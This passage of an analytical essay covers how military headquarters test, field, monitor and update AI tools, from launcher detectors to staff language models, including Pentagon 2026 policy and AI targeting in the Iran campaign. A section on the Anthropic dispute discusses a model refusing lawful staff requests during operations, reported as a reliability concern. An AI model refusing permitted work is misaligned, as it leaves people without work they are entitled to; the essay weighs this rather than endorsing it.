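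Under the decision rule, the commander needs only good evidence that the model's precision exceeds the minimum for the task, not an exact error rate. For choosing images, the minimum is about 5 per cent. If analysts check ten randomly chosen alerts from different flights and two are right, the headquarters can be 90 per cent confident that precision is above 5 per cent. For strike nominations, the minimum is 98 per cent, and reaching the same confidence would take 114 correct nominations in a row.

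A commander can use a barely tested model when a reliable check would catch its errors before they caused any serious harm, but can't justify relying on it when its output is the main reason for using force. Urgency may change what is feasible, but it isn't evidence of how well the model works.

### The January strategy and the June memorandum

American commanders now make these decisions under pressure to adopt AI quickly. The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, directs the department's chief AI office to set up a schedule with suppliers that lets the department deploy the latest models "within 30 days of public release" (Department of War, 2026). Meeting that schedule is to be a primary criterion for buying models. The schedule is for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, so it affects the staff's language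 model more than the launcher detector.

Under the strategy, a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive tests that no statute requires. The strategy also calls for measuring deployment speed, usage and effect on the mission, but it sets no minimum performance that a model must reach before a force relies on it.

President Trump signed a broader order on 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its public text calls for making the most advanced models widely available "without delay", but it does not contain the one-month deployment rule that War on the Rocks also attributes to it. The only 30-day limit in the text is for reporting exceptions to a contracting rule. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex.

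Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed of adoption first. The memorandum does emphasize speed, but it also requires testing. It requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it gave the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods. War on the Rocks objects that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. The memorandum does assign the test methods to named officials, but a planned AI test range depends on funding from Congress.

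Neither public text requires a commander to rely on a new model for a particular task. A staff could receive a model on day 30 and use it only to format messages while testers test it for other tasks. A month is enough for some useful tests. At five minutes an answer, one officer could grade the 500 answers in the earlier language-model test in about 42 hours. Comparing 12 staffs with and without the model would take much longer, so a model that has passed only the shorter test should not draft plans unless someone checks them.

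### Fielding early or testing first

The strongest argument for early fielding is the harm that delay could cause. With operator B's acceptance rates, the detector would help the invented headquarters find about 50 more launchers in every 100 images that show one. At 100 such images a night, a 60-night wait would mean about 3,000 fewer sightings. Hegseth's strategy also describes military AI as a race and repeats his claim that moving too slowly is riskier than imperfect alignment, meaning behaviour that doesn't fully match what people want from a model. The strategy doesn't measure either risk.

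People who want testing first reply that nobody can know how much harm delay does without knowing that the model is better than current practice. The figure of 3,000 itself comes from a test. A detector that sent analysts to the wrong images would lose sightings every night, and fielding it sooner would make those losses start sooner.

Supporters of early fielding also expect to learn from use. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes Project Agincourt, a new Pentagon programme for robotic systems. It reports a promise by Owen West and Max Strasiser that the department would use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut. They also wrote that the new systems would not be "declared ready on paper".

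*Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When the program flew a real aircraft, its unusual manoeuvres led the safety pilots on board to switch it off. Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report on testing, concluded that developers need to involve operators long before the operational test. The case also supports testing, because the DARPA team learned of the problem on a test flight with a pilot ready to take over, a safeguard that would be absent in combat.

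Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, accepts much of the case for speed. He said at the same event that the military may need to test AI in individual units during a war, because it can't send every update to a central facility. But he warned that fielding systems as fast as possible to keep up with China is risky, because some of them will fail on the battlefield and the enemy will try to counter them.

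An article in War on the Rocks argues that testing speeds up adoption because operators bypass systems they don't trust. This is plausible for weapons, but the article gives no adoption figures, and GenAI.mil gained almost 1.7 million users without published test results for their tasks. The article also cites a benchmark called HalluLens, on which models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. A supporter of early use could fairly reply that these scores don't measure the error rate of a staff tool, which usually answers from documents. The staff would need their own test to measure that rate.

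Much of the disagreement comes from discussing very different tasks together. Wallin worries that the Pentagon moves too slowly because it tests personnel software and weapons by the same criteria. A 30-day target seems reasonable for personnel software, where an officer can correct a mistake the next day, but it is a poor target for strike nominations.

Some tasks are both urgent and dangerous. If missing an incoming missile is as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, firing is justified once the probability that the target is a missile exceeds 50 per cent, and people could die if deployment is delayed a year for more tests. A force then has good reason to field a system early, but it should restrict where the system may fire and train crews on its known errors, as the Patriot shootdowns showed.

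### AI targeting in the 2026 Iran campaign

The American campaign against Iran in early 2026, Operation Epic Fury, is the largest recent case of a force using AI in targeting. US Central Command claimed its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. War on the Rocks reports 13,000 strikes over 38 days, citing Pentagon data.

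The evidence about AI's role is weaker. War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used Claude, through the Maven Smart System, to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Segye Ilbo, again relaying the Post, reports that the military used Claude to identify about 1,000. These may be the same targets that Central Command counted as struck, but a listed target was not necessarily struck. It is also unclear from the reports whether Claude found new targets or mainly sorted ones that planners already had.

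The Pentagon says its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously and that a person is always involved in critical decisions, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the targets. If two officers had each spent 20 minutes on every one of 1,000 targets, the work would have occupied about 83 people for one eight-hour shift. This is feasible for a large command, but no published figures show how many people checked the proposed targets or how many they rejected. War on the Rocks relays a claim from Project Maven of 5,000 targets in a day, which would take more than 400 people at the same pace.

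Human checks may become lighter in future. NDTV, relaying Bloomberg, reports that the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The document describes current practice as people initiating actions, and envisions systems in which AI initiates them while people monitor. It also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". For the invented headquarters, such a change would mean moving from a required check to nearly full use, which would need much stronger test evidence.

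Very little test evidence about the tools used in Iran is public. Maven's 2024 scores predate the campaign, and they measure how well it recognises objects, not how well a language model generates or ranks targets. The number of strikes can't substitute for test evidence, because a fast process can also produce wrong targets quickly.

A strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation but does not appear to have published a finding on whether AI played any part. Until it does, the strike is not evidence for or against a particular model, but it shows how much can depend on verifying a target.

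### The Anthropic dispute and fitness for use

Another question about a model's fitness for use, raised by the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, is whether it will carry out a lawful task when a staff needs it. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that, according to Anthropic's court petition, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government, then insisted on "all lawful uses" in September 2025. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

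The Pentagon regards those limits as a threat to reliability. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing national-security functions. A commander has good reason to share the concern, because a model that refuses a request during an operation is unfit for that task even if its answers are otherwise excellent.

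Anthropic's position also concerns fitness, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current frontier models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. On that view, the restriction excludes a use for which the model is unfit, much as the test agency excluded snow. An openly stated restriction is also easier to plan around than a hidden fault. In August a federal court in California set aside a parallel designation under a different law, finding that that law's definition did not cover good-faith enforcement of contractual limits, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the Washington court to reconsider, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, still treated a rehearing as an open question on 20 November.

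The judges were interpreting procurement laws, and their rulings don't measure how often Claude refuses lawful requests or gets targets wrong. A test agency could measure refusals by sending the model 200 lawful requests taken from the staff's real work. If the model refused none, the agency could be 90 per cent confident that the model would refuse fewer than about 1.2 per cent of similar requests. The test wouldn't show whether the answers were right. It also wouldn't show what a supplier might change later, so the headquarters would need control over updates and a way to work without the model. A replacement that accepts every lawful request removes the Pentagon's worry about refusals, but the staff still has to test whether it can do the work.

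## Reassessing after updates, drift and moves to a new theatre

A test report describes one version of a system under the conditions of its tests, so it goes out of date when either changes. The launcher detector's report therefore has an expiry date, and it lapses early if anyone changes the system or moves it to a new theatre. New enemy tactics or a new shift of analysts can make the report just as unreliable, possibly without anyone noticing.

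Under the Department of Defense manual on testing AI, the programme manager must write down the criteria that will trigger new operational tests after fielding. The test strategy must also name the measures that testers will re-evaluate as sensors, data feeds and threats change. The manual leaves the criteria and the size of each retest to the programme. For the invented headquarters, the criteria and retests might look like this.

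| What changes | Smallest retest |
|---|---|
| Alert threshold | Rescore the saved test results at the new threshold and recalculate the number of alerts per night |
| Onboard computer or its software | Run the same images through the old and new set-ups and examine every disagreement |
| Detector retrained or replaced | Rerun the independent test set, compare each condition, and test operators on cases that only the new version gets wrong |
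| Camera or data link | Score labelled images from the new equipment, then fly a few missions with it |
| Enemy starts using nets or decoys | Score new images of launchers and decoys set out in the same way |
| New analysts | Give them the test with 100 right and wrong alerts |
| Language model, its standing instructions or its document collection | Rerun the saved prompts and add some new ones |
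| New theatre | Label a sample of local images and run a short operational test |
| New task, such as sending alerts straight to the target list | Run a new operational test and a new staff test |
| No known change, but the report has expired | Audit a random sample of recent outputs |

If the system fails the small test, the agency moves on to a larger one. The independent test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a contractor who learns each version's score can choose the version that happens to suit those images. The agency should tell the contractor as little as possible about the results and keep adding images from new flights. According to the manual, the set should grow over time.

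Suppose the headquarters moves from the desert to a jungle coast. Rerunning the old test set would only confirm that the detector still works as it did over the desert. The agency can run the detector on local images while analysts search them without seeing its output, and label a random sample of those images. It can then park launchers under the trees and fly the whole system over them. If the cell succeeds on all 11 flights, the agency can claim 80 per cent reliability with 90 per cent confidence. At three flights a day, that takes four days. Until then, the commander should treat the jungle as an untested condition, like night images.

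### When a better model makes a team worse

Retraining can improve a model's score and still increase the number of errors that reach the commander. Suppose the old version of a model is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one on 930, but the new one fails 40 cases that the old one got right. The operators have learned where the old version fails, so they check those 100 cases, catching 80 per cent of the errors, and accept the model's answer on the other 900. If they keep checking the same cases after the update, the number of errors that reach the commander rises from 20 to 46.

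| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors | 100 | 70 |
| Errors in cases that operators check | 100 | 30 |
| Errors in cases that operators no longer check | 0 | 40 |
| Errors that reach the commander | 20 | 46 |

The model makes 30 fewer errors, but more than twice as many reach the commander. With the same 930 right answers, eight new errors would be enough to make the team perform worse than before the update. Operators who had never checked the model's answers would have passed on 70 errors instead of 100. The update makes performance worse for operators who had learned the old version's weaknesses, as their training intended.

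Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, call an update compatible if it adds no errors in cases the old version got right. They measure compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. Here that share is 860 / 900, or about 96 per cent.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), a workshop version of the paper, describes the game they used to test the effect. Online workers decided whether boxes were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could also have the answer worked out for them, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so always accepting its advice earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn when it failed, such as on blue squares.

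After 75 of the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. Teams did better when the update added no new kinds of error, for example by limiting the failures to small blue squares, but when it did add new kinds, they did worse than teams whose Marvin had stayed at 80 per cent. Performance settled again as workers learned the new pattern, which they could do because they saw the result after every round. That rarely happens in combat.

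Bansal and colleagues also retrained models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The new versions scored better but kept only 40 to 76 per cent of the old versions' right answers. They had learned from 5,000 examples instead of 200, a much bigger change than most updates, so a military model would probably keep more. Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty during training:

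total penalty = ordinary penalty for errors + λ × extra penalty for errors on examples the old version got right

A larger λ preserves more of the old version's right answers but eventually lowers accuracy. In the experiments, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to individual users, with gains that varied widely among them. Personalization would suit a headquarters poorly, because two analysts could get different alerts from the same image.

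Operators may not notice an update. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 online participants to match American Civil War portraits using face recognition software that switched at random between an old and a new model. Participants had to say whether the model had changed since their last search. They were right 49 per cent of the time, about what guessing would achieve, even though the old model returned an average of 378 results and the new one 20. They reported a change slightly more often when there had been none. Analysts who use one detector every night might do better than people who made eight searches, but a headquarters shouldn't rely on them to notice an update.

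The new model found 76 per cent of the true matches, compared with 54 per cent for the old one. Participants' recall rose from 56 to 63 per cent, which Mohanty and colleagues describe as a minimal improvement. But this recall counts only matches that the model had already returned, so it leaves out the benefit of the new model returning more of them. Participants and model together probably gained more than 7 percentage points.

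*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues that users may defer to a new version simply because it is the latest. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse. Operators who did the same would keep accepting the model's answers even though more of those answers were wrong.

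### Monitoring when the right answer is rarely known

Performance can also drift without any update, as crews adapt or the season changes. The manual requires test organisations to enable timely detection of data drift. The Department of Defense guidebook on developmental testing recommends setting performance thresholds that trigger intervention. It also warns that programmes will have to keep paying for test teams and equipment that they would normally give up after fielding. But a force searching for launchers seldom learns which images really contained one, so it has to judge the model's performance from several kinds of incomplete evidence.

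**Input checks** take the least effort. Software can compare each night's images with the test images for brightness, sharpness, terrain and snow, and count the alerts. A sudden change is a good reason to investigate, but a steady count isn't evidence that the detector still works. If recall fell from 90 to 60 per cent, the expected number of alerts would fall only from 585 to 555 a night, and ordinary variation could easily hide that drop.

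**Audits** measure errors directly. Every night, an analyst could open 100 randomly chosen images that the detector had not flagged, which takes less than two hours. Over 30 nights, the analyst would expect to find about three missed launchers if recall is still 90 per cent, and about 13 if it has fallen to 60 per cent. The headquarters could decide in advance to investigate if the analyst finds eight or more. If the misses are unrelated and the analyst overlooks none, this rule would raise a false alarm about 2 per cent of the time and detect the fall about 94 per cent of the time. Detection would take weeks, so the headquarters should run extra audits after a known change.

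**Operator reports** can arrive much sooner. The screen could have a button for reporting a wrong alert, and the headquarters should review the reports every day. A week without reports is still weak evidence that nothing is wrong, because operators see false alarms but rarely see misses, and they may have a poor idea of where a model fails. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people looked for stalled blood vessels in videos with an AI assistant, and 72 per cent afterwards said they didn't know, or weren't sure, what types of error it made. Of the 33 people whose assistant the researchers had tuned to avoid one type of error more than the other, 21 thought it made both equally often.

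**Delayed confirmation** comes from ground troops, later satellite images or captured records. It is often the best evidence available, but it can arrive too late. If the contractor updates the detector every two weeks and confirmation takes three, the evidence will always apply to a version that the headquarters no longer uses.

A force also tends to confirm only the detections it acted on. Suppose the detector raises 1,000 alerts. The force sends aircraft to the 100 with the highest confidence and finds 80 launchers, so it records a precision of 80 per cent. An analyst then follows up a random 90 of the other 900 alerts and finds that nine are real, which suggests about 90 real launchers among the 900. Precision across all the alerts is therefore about (80 + 90) / 1,000, or 17 per cent. Medical researchers call this distortion verification bias. It arises in their field because doctors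 are more likely to order a definitive test for patients whose first test was positive.

Missed launchers never enter these records. If crews start hiding launchers under nets, the detector may miss most of them while about 80 per cent of its high-confidence reports of launchers in the open are still correct, so the records would show no decline. Retraining on them could make the problem worse, because they contain many examples of launchers the detector already finds and almost none of the kind it misses. The headquarters should therefore reserve a few flights to check randomly chosen alerts and randomly chosen areas without alerts.

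### Changing versions and changing back

Monitoring works only if the headquarters knows which version produced each output. The manual requires test plans to track changes to data and models through version numbers. For the detector, a version should include the alert threshold, the image-processing software and the camera settings as well as the model. Every alert should carry its version number, so that a confirmation in June counts towards the version that raised the alert in May.

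The agency can run a new version silently alongside the old one before anyone relies on it. The comparison is easy if the model gives only yes-or-no answers. In the example with 1,000 cases, the two versions disagree on 110. The old one is right on 40 of these and the new one on 70. Testers need the correct answers for only those 110 cases to establish that the new version gets 30 more right. They would still need the full test to measure either version's accuracy, because checking the disagreements doesn't reveal the 30 errors that both versions make.

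The agency can also use the 40 new errors to brief operators. In a second study by Mohanty and colleagues, ten regular users of a photo-identification site learned only that a new model was available. They developed conflicting theories about how it worked, and some thought it was faster than the old one, although both took the same time. A more useful briefing for the analysts might read: "Version 2.5 finds more launchers in snow. It misses launchers on wet concrete that 2.4 found, so open images of wet concrete even if there is no alert." The agency could let analysts practise on 20 of the 40 cases and test them on the other 20. Neither Bansal and colleagues nor Mohanty and colleagues tested such a briefing, so the headquarters should measure whether it works.

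If the new version causes trouble, the headquarters may need to go back to the old one. It can do so only if the old version remains installed and works with the current camera and data link. The watch officer should have authority to switch back at night without calling the contractor, and the shift should practise doing so. With written criteria for reverting, such as two missed launchers on wet concrete in a week, the officer would not have to argue for the decision.

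For operators, reverting to the old version is another update. The old version fails 70 cases that the new one gets right, and analysts may have stopped checking some of them, so they need a short briefing when reverting too. If a change in the enemy or the theatre caused the problem, the earlier version may be no safer, and the headquarters should fall back on unaided analysts.

### Language models that the supplier updates remotely

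A supplier can change a language model on its own computers without anyone at the headquarters installing anything. The manual excludes generative AI, and the guidebook leaves it to future editions, so the headquarters has to obtain the information it needs through the contract. The supplier should disclose:

- the exact version that answers each request, under a name that never passes to a different version
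- the date of each planned change, and how long the old version will remain available
- changes to the hidden instructions, safety filters, search tools and default settings, any of which can alter answers even if the model is the same
- whether the service sends some requests to a different or smaller model
- the tasks on which the supplier's own tests found the new version worse
- emergency changes, on the day they happen
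- whether it keeps the headquarters' prompts or trains on them, since that could spoil the test questions

The headquarters can partly check these disclosures by sending the same 50 prompts every night. A sudden change in the pass rate would be a reason to ask the supplier what happened.

Under the January strategy's 30-day target, a staff could receive new models faster than officers can grade them. Automated regression tests can help by rerunning saved tasks after every change and checking for worse results. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*, a presentation by the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO), recommends connecting tests to the software that manages model versions, so that test plans run automatically. In the earlier test with 500 answers, half came from tasks with definite answers, such as listing shortages from a supply table. Software could mark those in minutes, which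 would cut the officers' grading from about 42 hours to 21.

The results need careful reading because the model's answers vary by chance. Suppose the new version fails nine prompts that the old one passed, and passes six that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 60 per cent of the time. A test with 50 separate checks, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would flag two or three problems on average after an update that changed nothing. The agency should rerun the flagged checks before it blocks an update.

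Passing a regression test is also limited evidence for allowing a task that the commander had forbidden. If the new version answers all eight saved questions about amended orders correctly, this shows only that its success rate on such questions is at least about 75 per cent, at 90 per cent confidence. The supplier may also have trained the model on those eight questions.

Saved prompts can't reveal failures in work that the staff started doing last week. They also don't show how officers respond to a new version that writes more persuasively or shows less of its uncertainty. The presentation says it is even more vital than before to test people and generative AI as a unit. If the supplier of an automatic grader updates it, scores can change even when the model under test hasn't, so the agency should freeze the grader's version too. It should also add a fresh sample of real requests every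 month and have officers grade some of the answers.

Research on testing systems that keep changing has lost some of its support in the Pentagon. *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes a university programme that developed recommendations for evaluating AI while forces use it, and planned to try its methods on real military programmes the following year. The testing office's directorate for policy and emerging technologies sponsored the work, but the office has since lost that directorate.
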